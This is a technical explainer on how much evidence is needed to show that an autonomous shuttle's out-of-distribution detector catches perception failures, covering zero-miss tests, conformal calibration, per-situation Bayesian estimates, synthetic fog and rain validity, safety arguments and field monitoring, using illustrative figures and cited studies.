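Under the shuttle's failure budget, its detector may miss at most 1% of the component's dangerous failures at each of levels 2, 3 and 4. A coverage claim adds a confidence level to that limit, here 95%. The shuttle's figures are illustrative. If a separate sensor works alongside a learned detector, the engineers test them together and count a failure as caught when either raises an alarm in time.

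### The zero-miss test

The simplest test is to collect encounters on which the component fails and check that the detector catches them all. If the detector's true miss rate is m, it catches n independent failures in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. A detector that misses 1% of failures can therefore pass by luck, and the engineers need enough failures to keep the chance of that below 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

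n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

A test needs 299 failures, all caught, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. For other small miss rates m, the number of failures needed is roughly 3/m. The shuttle's engineers also considered a stricter limit of 0.18% at level 4, to protect hand-cyclists, which would take 1,663 failures, again all caught.

As with the fog bounds, each claim needs higher confidence when all of them must hold at once. To have 95% confidence in all three levels together, the engineers divide the 5% risk by three. Testing each level then requires 408 failures, or 1,224 in total.

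One miss doesn't rule out a miss rate below 1%, but it makes the test longer. The chance of at most one miss has to be below 5%:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This gives 473 failures for one level, or 603 per level for a joint claim about three levels. If the engineers stop at 299 failures with one miss, they can claim only that the miss rate is below 1.6%.

Testers have to choose between the two plans before they start. Suppose they plan for 299 tests, see one miss and decide to continue to 473. A detector with a miss rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Li and colleagues derived a bound for repeated checks that avoids this problem.

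A good detector can also fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 failures. At a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance of passing is 74%, or 92% under the plan that allows one miss in 473. A developer whose detector only just meets the limit can therefore expect to need a much longer test.

### From failures to hours on the road

At level 2, the shuttle has 0.09 encounters an hour and the component fails on 1% of them, so it fails 0.0009 times an hour. Collecting 299 failures takes about 332,000 hours. Level 3 takes the same time because its encounters are ten times rarer but the component fails on 10% of them. At level 4, the component fails 0.0005 times an hour, so collecting 299 failures takes 598,000 hours.

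The shuttle can collect evidence for all three levels at once, so the total testing time is the time needed for level 4. At 3,000 hours a year, one shuttle would need almost 200 years. A fleet of 100 would need two years, and during that time it would need attendants ready to brake, because nobody would yet know whether the detector worked.

Staged tests change which level is hardest to test. If the component fails on half of the encounters at level 4, engineers can expect 299 failures from about 600 staged encounters. They would need about 3,000 encounters at level 3 and 30,000 at level 2, where the component usually works. Artificial fog and rain are most useful at level 2 because a computer can easily generate 30,000 encounters.

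Weather alarms can need less testing if they come from a separate instrument, such as the visibility sensor. If that sensor's mistakes are independent of the component's failures, its miss rate is the same whether or not the component fails. The engineers can then test it on any 299 encounters at level 2, which takes about 3,300 hours. But a bank of fog 30 metres ahead could hide a pedestrian while the air around the sensor is clear. The sensor would then miss the fog just when the component fails, and the test would underestimate the miss rate.

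### When staged and synthetic tests count

An artificial test can count towards the 299 only if its strength matches its label, it makes the component fail as the real condition would, and it gives the detector no clue that the real condition would not.

Even the strength of artificial rain is uncertain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that at CARISSMA, a German test facility with an outdoor rain system, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm an hour produced measured averages of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm an hour. Xia and colleagues then sampled 45 points in a rain area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. One path through it was equivalent to natural rain of 11.5 mm an hour and another to 8.3 mm an hour. The shuttle's boundary between levels 2 and 3 is 10 mm an hour, so two tests in the same area could belong to different levels.

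Test rain must match real rain in drop size as well as intensity, because drops of different sizes scatter light differently. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in which lidar detected fewer points on a target as the rain grew heavier, but the number partly recovered at the heaviest setting. The experimenters attributed the recovery to changes in the nozzles and the spray. To check for such effects, Xia and colleagues compare drop sizes and speeds with about 10,000 samples of real rain, and lidar readings with 728 real recordings. The shuttle's engineers would need a similar comparison for the camera.

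A common first step with computer-generated weather is to match the appearance of real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, adjusts its rain and snow until certain image statistics fall within the middle 80% of values for real weather. The paper acknowledges that this does not check whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather. *FogDrive* (2026) provides driving scenes at three calibrated fog densities and advises users to validate any result on real measurements. Its fog leaves radar unaffected by design, so a test on this data would make a radar backup look immune to fog.

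Some evidence suggests that networks respond differently to real and synthetic fog. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), networks trained only on synthetic fog did slightly worse on real fog than a network trained only on clear-weather data. The experiment concerned training rather than testing, but if networks responded to both kinds of fog in the same way, training on synthetic fog should have improved performance on real fog.

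The benchmark results that favour synthetic corruption are also weakest for the conditions where the shuttle needs them. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a strong correlation between artificial and real conditions for snow and for the average of all corruptions, but a weak one for fog and brightness changes. The average is therefore poor support for a claim about fog or dusk.

Engineers can check the component's response by recording encounters in real fog, then adding artificial fog to clear recordings from the same places to match the measured visibility. Suppose the component fails on 20 of 200 real encounters and 22 of 200 synthetic ones. The failure rates are similar, but the component may have failed for different reasons in real and synthetic fog.

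Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, developed a way to look for such differences. For each image, they search for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The areas that change most are those the output depends on. They compare these areas in a real street scene and its synthetic counterpart.

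Safaei and colleagues tested three networks, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Using 96 scenes and ten image generators, they made 2,880 comparisons. In 426 of them, or 15%, the synthetic image ranked high for appearance and agreement of outputs, but the network relied on noticeably different parts of it. The 15% depends on how they ranked the cases, and using a different method to find the important areas changed the ranking of the generators for two of the three networks. They offer their method as a diagnostic, not as a safety certificate, but it is still a good way to choose which synthetic scenes an engineer should inspect.

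The detector needs its own comparison, because it may react to something that only artificial fog has, such as a perfectly smooth texture. Suppose it raises an alarm on 199 of the 200 synthetic encounters but only 180 of the real ones. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, and synthetic tests would make the detector look better than it is. Staged tests carry the same risk, since a dummy on a hand-cycle may look stranger than a living rider and so be easier to detect.

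A small set of real failures can reveal the worst mismatches. If the detector catches all 29 real failures in a test, engineers can rule out a miss rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. At level 3, they could expect 29 failures from 290 encounters, which they could record much faster in a foggier place than on the shuttle's route.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) similarly reports over 10,000 simulated scenarios and a few runs in a real vehicle. The real runs helped to calibrate the simulation and also showed the decline in perception that it predicted. For a coverage claim, engineers should use separate runs to calibrate the simulation and to test its predictions, because a simulation will agree with the runs used to adjust it.

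Catching synthetic inputs should count in the detector's favour only after these comparisons, but missing them can count against it from the start, since each miss is a reason to investigate.

### Calibrating an alarm with few failures

The zero-miss test checks a finished detector, while conformal prediction uses past failures to set the alarm threshold and needs fewer of them. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a system that warns drivers when another vehicle will come too close. Software predicts where nearby vehicles will go, and the predicted distance serves as a danger score.

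Suppose the shuttle's engineers have the detector's alarm scores for 99 failures of the component. They set the threshold at the lowest score, so the detector would have caught all 99 failures. When the component fails again, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. It has a 1/100 chance of being the lowest, in which case the detector misses the failure.

In general, with M unsafe examples and a chosen setting ε, Luo and colleagues prove that:

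miss rate ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

The number of unsafe examples needed is roughly 1 divided by the target rate, so a target of 5% needs about 20 and a target of 1% needs about 100. With fewer examples, the method can meet the target only by always raising an alarm. The researchers recommend using about 50% more than the minimum to keep false alarms low.

Tests of the method used two driving datasets, one with 50 to 70 unsafe examples and the other with about 50. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the bound, and the false alarm rate on the first dataset was well below 1%. On a robot that picks up objects, a setting of 5% gave a miss rate of 5% and false alarms on 11% of successful grasps.

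The bound on misses holds no matter how poor the danger score is. When the researchers replaced the robot's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system raised false alarms on at least 90% of good grasps. The bound is therefore useful to the shuttle only if a test also shows that false alarms stay below about 0.8% of level 0 encounters.

### An average compared with a 95% claim

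The conformal guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. They have only one. If its 99 failures happen to be easy ones, the threshold will be too high. The chance that the finished detector really misses more than 1% of failures is:

0.99⁹⁹ = 37%

The chance that the monitor misses more than 2% of failures is 14%. With 299 failures in the calibration set, the chance that it misses more than 1% falls to 5%, the same result as in the zero-miss test. A claim with 95% confidence therefore requires about three times as many failures as a guarantee about the average miss rate.

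Luo and colleagues describe a much larger gap. They correctly note that catching 30 dangerous situations out of 30 doesn't prove a miss rate below 5%, since a detector with a 5% miss rate would do so 21% of the time. They then use a general inequality that requires a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the maximum miss rate claimed. For a 1% miss rate at 95% confidence, that is about 15,000 examples. But the inequality covers any number of misses. If the detector misses none, an exact calculation shows that 299 examples are enough.

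The conformal method's one real advantage is that it requires only that the calibration examples and each new case be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. New cases can be related to each other, as encounters on the same foggy morning are. Luo and colleagues note that the method suits an individual driver, who will rarely face two dangerous situations, better than a company with a large fleet, where many vehicles may miss dangerous situations at once. The shuttle's operator is in the same position as the company.

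Exchangeability breaks down when the new failures come from a different kind of shift. Suppose the engineers calibrate on fog, where the component's failures have alarm scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 5.7 misses 1% of these failures. If failures with hand-cycles average 5 with the same spread, the detector misses about 75% of them, even though the calculation for fog was correct.

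A change in how often failures occur does not weaken the guarantee, because the method uses only the unsafe examples. Engineers can therefore stage as many failures as they like, provided these resemble the failures that occur in operation. Luo and colleagues leave guarantees under distribution shift and for separate conditions, such as rain, to future work. They also suggest collecting a new calibration set after a shift, which is feasible for fog but not for an object nobody has seen before.

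### What engineers can promise without failures

Developers of a new robot often have many recordings of success and hardly any of failure. One chapter of the dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor for robots that learned their movements from human demonstrations. The robot repeatedly plans a short series of movements and carries out only the first few, so consecutive plans overlap. One part of Sentinel measures how much the plans differ where they overlap and adds up the differences during the task. A second part uses a vision-language model to check whether a video shows the robot making progress.

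Agia sets the disagreement threshold using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for a real robot that pushes a chair. At the chosen setting, about 95% of successful runs stay below the threshold. He proves a limit on false alarms for new successful runs from the same distribution as the original ones. He states that he has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and that such a guarantee would require recordings of failures.

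The limit on false alarms also depends on the number of runs. If the threshold is the highest score among 10 successful runs, the next successful run exceeds it with probability 1/11, or about 9%, so 10 runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%.

In tests on the real robot, the complete monitor detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. But a monitor that missed a quarter of all failures would still detect 10 out of 10 about 6% of the time. The detection rate also depends on the kind of failure tested. In simulated tasks where the robot steadily did the wrong thing, the disagreement measure alone detected 44% of failures, compared with 93% for the two parts together. Testing only on successful runs would not have revealed this weakness, however many runs there were.

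The shuttle's engineers can quickly make the same kind of claim about false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur in less than 0.8% of level 0 encounters, they need 373 such encounters without a false alarm, or about 40 hours of service. They can publish that result within the first two weeks, but it isn't evidence that the detector catches anything.

### Separate evidence for each situation

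*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) is a method that keeps the evidence for each operating condition separate. It divides an ODD into situations, each a combination of conditions. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. The method assumes that the component's failure rate is roughly constant within each situation.

For each situation, the method counts successes r and failures s, and adds two notional observations to represent ignorance. It then calculates three numbers that sum to 1:

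belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The estimated success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. This is Bayesian updating that starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible, and each new observation changes the success and failure counts. When it is unclear which situation applied, the method divides the observation between the possible situations. For example, a failure that had an 80% chance of happening in rain and a 20% chance of happening in dry weather adds 0.8 to the rain failure count and 0.2 to the dry-weather failure count.

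The method then combines the situations into one overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. Unlike a simple pooled count, this estimate includes the uncertainty from situations with few tests and from estimating how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged towards the true rates, with narrow ranges for common situations and wide ranges for rare ones. The conditions were favourable because failure rates were constant within each situation and the method was always given the correct situation. The simulation therefore didn't test how the method divides an observation between situations when it's uncertain which one applies.

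In the second experiment, the researchers ran YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on the 10,000 validation images from BDD100K, a large public collection of driving images. They counted how many of the people in those images the detector found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
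| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is precise to within about 0.6 percentage points, but it is far from the true figure for fog at dawn or dusk. The 22 people observed in those conditions are fewer than one in a thousand of the total, so the object detector could have missed them all without visibly changing the pooled figure. If the 22 observations were independent, the true share would be between 8% and 45%, which is clearly worse than in daylight. Some of the people may have been in the same image, which would widen that range.

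The combined estimate was also 65.3%, but its uncertainty was about 21 times the pooled value. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the ratio was between 15 and 25. By the method's formula, an uncertainty 21 times as large corresponds to about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. That makes the margin of error less than five times as wide, nearly 3 percentage points instead of 0.6. Even the wider margin describes an average, so the engineers still need the separate row for fog.

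Herd and colleagues also changed the starting assumption from pessimistic to optimistic. This changed the estimate for clear days by less than 0.1 percentage points, but raised the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 21.7% to 28.3%. In the extreme case of trucks on foggy nights, the data included only one truck, which the object detector missed. The resulting estimate of 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67, was little more than the starting assumption.

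Mistakes about the situation were more serious. The researchers moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations, as a faulty weather label would, and the estimates for those situations rose. They conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and don't cause overconfidence, but their formulas imply overconfidence where there has been little testing. If only 1% of the clear-day observations are mislabeled as foggy, the estimate for fog rises from 25% to 51% and its uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. With 10%, the estimate is 63% and the uncertainty is 0.004.

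The shuttle's engineers could use the same counts for the detector, treating each caught failure as a success. After 98 catches and no misses, the estimated miss rate is 1%. But there is still a 37% probability that the true rate is above 1%, and this probability falls below 5% only after 298 catches with no misses. The Bayesian estimate needs almost as many failures as the conformal average, and the Bayesian 95% claim needs almost as many as the zero-miss test. Bayesian updating reduces the number of failures needed only if the engineers can justify a more favourable prior. They should also base the claim on the 95% limit, not on the estimate.

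As the number of situations grows, a given number of failures provides less evidence about each one. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, so engineers who need 299 failures per situation would need over 300,000 in total.

### How claims become inflated

Every calculation above treats the encounters as independent. If 299 frames come from eight crossings, the engineers have eight observations, and catching all eight supports only a miss rate below 31%. Luo and colleagues avoided this by using a single vehicle path from each scene. Synthetic weather makes the mistake easy to repeat, because 50 recordings at six fog strengths produce 300 test cases with only 50 different pedestrians. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is:

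effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of cases from each recording and ρ is the correlation between their results. With n = 300, k = 6 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 86, which supports a limit of about 3.4% instead of 1%.

Thresholds are another source of error. The conformal calculation accounts for engineers setting one threshold on the failures they count, but not for further adjustments. Suppose they divide 300 failures equally among five weather types and give each type its own threshold, just low enough to catch all 60. They catch all 300, but the expected miss rate for new failures is 1/61, or 1.6%. Trying many designs is worse. If 20 unrelated detectors each miss 1% of failures, the chance that at least one passes the zero-miss test is 64%. The engineers should settle the design before testing it on failures not used in its development.

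The test also depends on what assigns the levels. Suppose the component fails on 300 encounters in dense fog and the detector misses 30 of them because it scores them as familiar. If the detector's own score determines the level, those 30 are recorded as level 0. The level 3 record then shows 270 catches out of 270, although the true miss rate is 10%. The shuttle's levels therefore use separate instruments for weather and human judgement for content. The misfiled fog observations in *CUBICS* show that a few such errors can distort a small group.

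Finally, engineers tend to test the shifts that are easy to produce. Level 4 includes darkness, which needs only a night-time test, and hand-cycles, which need equipment and riders. If half of the level 4 failures in service involve hand-cycles and the detector misses 20% of those, the level's miss rate is at least 10%. A test with 299 failures, all in darkness, could still finish without a miss. Engineers have to match the mix of shifts in the test to the mix of failures in service, or make a separate claim for each type of shift. Herd and colleagues warn that failures may also cluster within a situation, under conditions that its definition doesn't specify, such as dark clothing at night.

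### Shifts nobody imagined

A staged test contains only what its planners thought of. The 299 failures support a claim about the kinds of encounter the engineers drew them from, and more tests of the same kinds don't extend that claim to others. Herd and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for *CUBICS*, whose overall estimate leaves out conditions that nobody has met or imagined.

Road time is better in this respect because it includes surprises in proportion to how often they happen. Over 598,000 hours, the shuttle has a 95% chance of meeting any particular kind of surprise that occurs once every 200,000 hours on average. It will often not meet rarer kinds, and there may be many of them.

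The Good-Turing estimate of 0.012 an hour covers only how often the shuttle will have a new kind of encounter. Engineers have no examples of those encounters from which to estimate the detector's miss rate, and the other results don't rule out a miss rate of 100%.

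## Building the safety argument and keeping it valid

To show that the shuttle is safe enough, engineers need a safety argument as well as test results. The argument divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Many engineers write it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format that links claims to evidence, context and assumptions, and marks any claim that still lacks support.

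### The shuttle's argument

The top claim is that the shuttle has at most 100 dangerous failures per million hours on its route. It depends on five other claims, which the engineers must make separately for each shift level. All the shuttle's figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Measured or judged | Assumption that would defeat the claim if false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition: encounters at a level are similarly difficult | Boundary tests with fog, dusk and hand-cycles | Weather measured; content judged from recordings | No common combination of mild shifts is far harder than the rest of its level |
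| Exposure: encounters are no more frequent than the budget states | 1,000-hour log, weather records, local knowledge | Measured at levels 0 to 2; largely judged at levels 3 and 4 | The logged months represent the whole year |
| Component failure: the probability is no higher than the budget states | Recorded, artificial and staged encounters | Measured for known types; judged for unseen ones | Artificial weather and staged people make the component fail as real ones do |
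| Detector: it misses at most 1% of failures at levels 2 to 4 | At least 299 failures per level, all caught | Measured for known types; judged for unseen ones | Failures in the test have the same mix of causes as failures in service |
| Fallback: it fails at most once in 10,000 uses | Braking trials, observation of traffic | Braking measured; other drivers' reactions largely judged | Drivers behind can see the shuttle stop, even in fog |

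At levels 0 and 1, the safety argument doesn't rely on the detector, so the component has to be reliable enough on its own. At level 0, it may fail in at most one encounter in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million encounters without a failure, or 319,000 hours of service. Level 1 takes about 30,000 encounters, or 60,000 hours, so the most familiar inputs need the most testing. The definition of level 1 is a particular concern because people with prams at dusk may be much harder to detect than anyone else at that level.

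At level 2, most of the test failures come from artificial weather, so the argument depends on how closely that weather matches real weather. At level 3, the exposure claim is based on nine encounters. At level 4, the tests cover hand-cycles and darkness but not people unlike anyone the engineers have imagined. For those people, the argument relies on the separate sensor that triggers braking for any solid object.

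The engineers can't yet make the top claim because, with the upper bounds on exposure from the 1,000-hour log, the hazard rate could be as high as 127 failures per million hours. If the same rates continued for 20,000 hours, tighter bounds would lower this figure to 98. A fleet of 100 shuttles could log those hours in less than a month, but the log would then cover only one season.

### When to write each claim

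A review by Hodge and colleagues divides development into system specification, data management, model learning, model verification, deployment and operation. Engineers should define the levels, the budget and the detector's requirements during specification. But they can't set the boundaries between levels until they have a trained model to test, so they must return to the specification after the first round of verification.

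The review advises engineers to state detector requirements as measurable rates, such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The shuttle's requirement could be that, on the final hardware, the detector raises an alarm in time for at least 99% of component failures at each of levels 2 to 4, and raises an alarm in no more than 0.8% of level 0 encounters. The review's own example counts OOD inputs instead of component failures, although the review also criticises researchers who treat "OOD" and "unsafe" as the same thing.

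They also want independent testers to verify the model and developers to see only the training data during training. For the shuttle, this separation would stop developers from adjusting the detector until it passed its test.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers from universities and vehicle companies, reports that many people in the car industry still write the safety argument last. It warns that an argument written after the tests tends to be built around whatever evidence is available. The shuttle's engineers could easily make this mistake, because a computer can generate thousands of fog encounters while each hand-cycle test needs a rider. If they wrote the argument first, they would see that hand-cycle evidence was missing before they spent the test budget on fog.

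### Arguments for a train and a truck

The safe.trAIn project developed a safety argument for a driverless regional train. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, describe its five pillars:

- development processes adapted to perception
- unconventional forms of redundancy
- an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour
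- tests with real and simulated data
- safety monitoring in operation, for which OOD detection is one possible method.

The shuttle relies much more heavily on its detector, without which the hazard rate would be about 24 times the budget. If the evidence for the detector proved wrong, the rest of the safety argument wouldn't be enough to establish that the shuttle meets its budget.

The project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target. At the shuttle's 10 encounters an hour, a 1% failure rate would mean one dangerous failure every 10 hours, which is 1,000 times the budget. The same rate would mean far fewer failures per hour on a railway if trains rarely meet an obstacle. An assessor therefore can't judge a per-demand target without a claim about how often the demand occurs.

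Comparing the train with a human driver might justify a looser target. Thomas and Conrad cite an analysis of railway accidents that found drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. They say it is unsettled whether human performance should be used as a benchmark.

They also discuss dividing the ODD into many small domains, each with its own requirements and tests. This resembles testing each type of encounter within a shift level, except that the small domains are not ordered from near to far. Engineers could use both, organising the tests by small domain and dividing the failure budget among shift levels.

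Loba and colleagues' example is an automated truck that drives between logistics hubs. Its ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. The top claim is that the truck doesn't cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three claims support this: the truck correctly determines its current conditions, including road type and the amount of snow; it recognises when they are outside the ODD; and it then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

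The general template for the argument contained only the first two claims. Loba and colleagues added the third for the truck, and they point out that such an omission means the template itself needs correcting. An argument can fail because a necessary claim is missing, even if there is good evidence for every claim it contains.

The truck's argument resembles the shuttle's plan for fog, in which an instrument detects the condition and triggers the fallback. It covers no case like the hand-cycle in sunshine, which is inside the ODD but unfamiliar to the component. The example also gives no failure rates, so it illustrates the structure of an argument but not how much evidence would be enough.

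### How the argument decays

A safety argument can become false even if the shuttle and its software don't change. Suppose a shuttle fails to brake for a hand-cyclist in daylight, and the attendant stops it in time. The component fails in half of level 4 encounters and the detector may miss 1% of those failures, so one missed failure is consistent with both claims.

The recordings, however, show ten times as many hand-cyclists as expected from the log, because a rehabilitation clinic has opened on the route, so the exposure claim is wrong. Level 4 exposure is now 0.01 encounters an hour. This raises the level's contribution from 5 to 51 failures per million hours and brings the total to 139. Hand-cyclists also make up a larger share of level 4 encounters than before, so the detector's miss rate for that level may no longer be valid.

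The engineers could get back within the budget by reducing the level 4 miss rate from 1% to about 0.22%. Alternatively, they could retrain the component until it fails on 10% of level 4 encounters instead of 50%, which would bring the total down to 99 if the miss rate stayed at 1%. In the meantime, the operator should suspend the service near the clinic or put attendants back on board.

Engineers can notice such changes earlier if they attach a safety performance indicator to each claim. Loba and colleagues suggest two for the truck: how often it fails to detect heavy snow, and how often its minimal risk manoeuvre succeeds. When an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may then adjust the threshold, change the truck or its ODD, or revise the argument.

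Adjusting the threshold is the response that takes the least work and is easiest to abuse. The shuttle's engineers should allow it only if the hazard rate, recalculated with the new threshold, is still within budget.

The operator can monitor exposure by comparing the number of encounters at each level with the budget every month. To track new types of shift, the people who grade the recordings can count encounters that match no existing type. The log suggested about 0.012 of these an hour, or 36 a year for one shuttle. A sustained rise above that rate would mean that the tests cover less of what the shuttle meets.

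A rise in alarms without a rise in failures is harder to interpret. New street lamps might make images look unfamiliar without making people harder to detect. Even then, if alarms rose from 0.1% to 1% of level 0 encounters, the extra uses of the fallback would add about 8 failures per million hours and take the shuttle over its budget.

Making the detector less sensitive would reduce alarms but could also make it miss more failures, so the engineers should first rerun the miss-rate tests at the new setting. They should also investigate a fall in alarms, since the weather may have improved or the visibility sensor may have stopped working.

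Changes also happen at different speeds. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot must notice at once, with crops that slowly grow around an agricultural robot. The shuttle must respond immediately to sudden fog, but tree growth along its route will show up only in comparisons over months.

### Monitoring with few labels

Checking whether the component failed requires the correct answer, called a label, which someone has to establish, usually by reviewing a recording. Operators can label only a small share of encounters, so several monitoring methods work with few labels or none.

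*SafeML* (2020) describes a monitoring method that needs no labels for the inputs received in service. The system uses the classifier's output if the distance between recent inputs and the training data is small, and switches to another method or calls a human operator if it is large.

SafeML also converts the distance into an estimate of the classifier's accuracy, but this estimate can be misleading. In one experiment, on artificial data with two classes that no straight line can separate, a linear classifier averaged 59% accuracy and scored 51% in its worst test. Five of the six distance measures estimated its accuracy at between 76% and 99%. For four classifiers better suited to the data, the same five measures came within 9 percentage points of the worst result. The inputs were familiar because they all came from the same dataset, but the linear classifier had never learned the task.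 So although a distance can reveal that inputs have changed, a small distance is no evidence that the component works.

The 2025 extension, *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, adds a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of a conclusion from several linked pieces of evidence. The example is a simulated platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a leader at a set distance and read speed-limit signs. SafeML compares the colours of each sign image with those of training images from the predicted class. The network combines the result with the vehicle's speed, distance from the leader and sensor quality to estimate the probability of each of six system states.

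When speed and distance were both acceptable, a SafeML warning raised the probability of the most serious state from 4% to 54%, and the vehicle would then fall back to a simpler form of cruise control. This is useful because a warning about the classifier affects the decision even when everything else looks normal. However, the network's probabilities would have to come from measured failures before an operator could treat the 54% as a real risk.

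The warnings need more testing. In two of the eight examples with a warning, the classifier had read the sign correctly, and the paper reports that SafeML also misses some errors. The paper describes the alarm rule inconsistently. Under its formula, a warning is raised if any one of three colour channels looks unusual, but a sentence below the formula requires all three. Both misread signs in the detailed results were unusual in all three channels, so we can't tell from them which rule the software used.

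Prediction-powered risk monitoring uses a few labels to correct many cheap guesses. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to supply artificial labels, then use real labels to measure how far the artificial ones are wrong. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

failure rate = (artificial rate on unreviewed cases) + (true rate on reviewed cases) − (artificial rate on reviewed cases)

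Suppose an automatic checker, which uses lidar and has no time limit, examines 10,000 of the shuttle's encounters at levels 2 and 3 and flags 2.0% as failures. People review another 500 and find 12 failures, or 2.4%. The checker flags 8 of those 12 and no others, or 1.6%. Correcting the checker's rate by the difference gives an estimate of 2.0 + (2.4 − 1.6) = 2.8%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the 500 reviewed encounters alone. A poor checker makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as people review a random sample. If they reviewed only encounters that triggered an alarm, the correction would be wrong for all the others.

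The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average failure rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. In a test on small photographs with gradually increasing noise, it received one real label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true average crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the real labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the true average crossed the limit at step 280, the new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only real labels did so at about step 530.

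The gain over real labels alone was therefore fairly small. Better artificial labels helped by raising the alarm sooner. In the language-model test, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest.

The method guarantees a limit on false alarms, which these tests set at 25% over the whole run. It doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a harmful shift, or that it will do so within a given time. For the shuttle, missing a harmful shift is more dangerous than a false alarm.

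Averaging since deployment also makes the monitor slower as good service accumulates. If the failure rate rises by an amount Δ after T hours, and the tolerance is ε, the true average crosses the limit only at:

t = TΔ / (Δ − ε)

If the rise is twice the tolerance, t = 2T, so after 1,000 good hours, even a perfect monitor of this kind could not raise an alarm until another 1,000 bad hours had passed. Restarting the average every month would shorten the delay, but each restart would add to the risk of a false alarm.

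The operator could use these methods together, reviewing more encounters when SafeML's distance changes and checking the reviewed sample to see whether failures had increased. Neither method could confirm the overall hazard rate quickly, because dangerous failures would be rare. At 93 failures per million hours, one shuttle would have one about every three and a half years, and even a fleet of 100 would have only about 28 a year.

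### Why retraining can undo the detector's evidence

When monitoring reveals a problem, developers usually retrain the component, which lowers its failure rate. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) shows that retraining can also change how well a safety monitor works. A monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous situations it detects and prevents from causing harm, depends on which situations the controller creates, and training can remove the ones the monitor handles well while leaving those it handles badly. Multiplying the component's new failure rate by the monitor's old miss rate, which would save a great deal of testing, can therefore give the wrong hazard rate.

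The researchers tested this with a simulated car that learned to drive by trial and error. A separate monitor, written as conventional software, detected obstacles with lidar and applied the brakes. The researchers saved five versions of the controller during training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios until it crashed or reached its destination. They replayed every run with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them.

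With twice the usual number of other vehicles, the second version of the controller crashed 0.69 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the fifth version crashed 0.51 times. The monitor prevented 75% of the second version's crashes but only 60% of the fifth's, so with the monitor active, the car crashed more often with the fifth version (0.20 times per kilometre) than with the second (0.17).

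Multiplying the fifth version's crash rate by the share of crashes the monitor had missed with the second version predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over four traffic conditions. The rate calculated with the correct coverage was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. Their car was extremely unsafe, and a well-trained system might behave differently. But engineers who reuse an old miss rate in a safety argument are assuming that the problem won't occur, and the experiment shows that they need evidence for that assumption.

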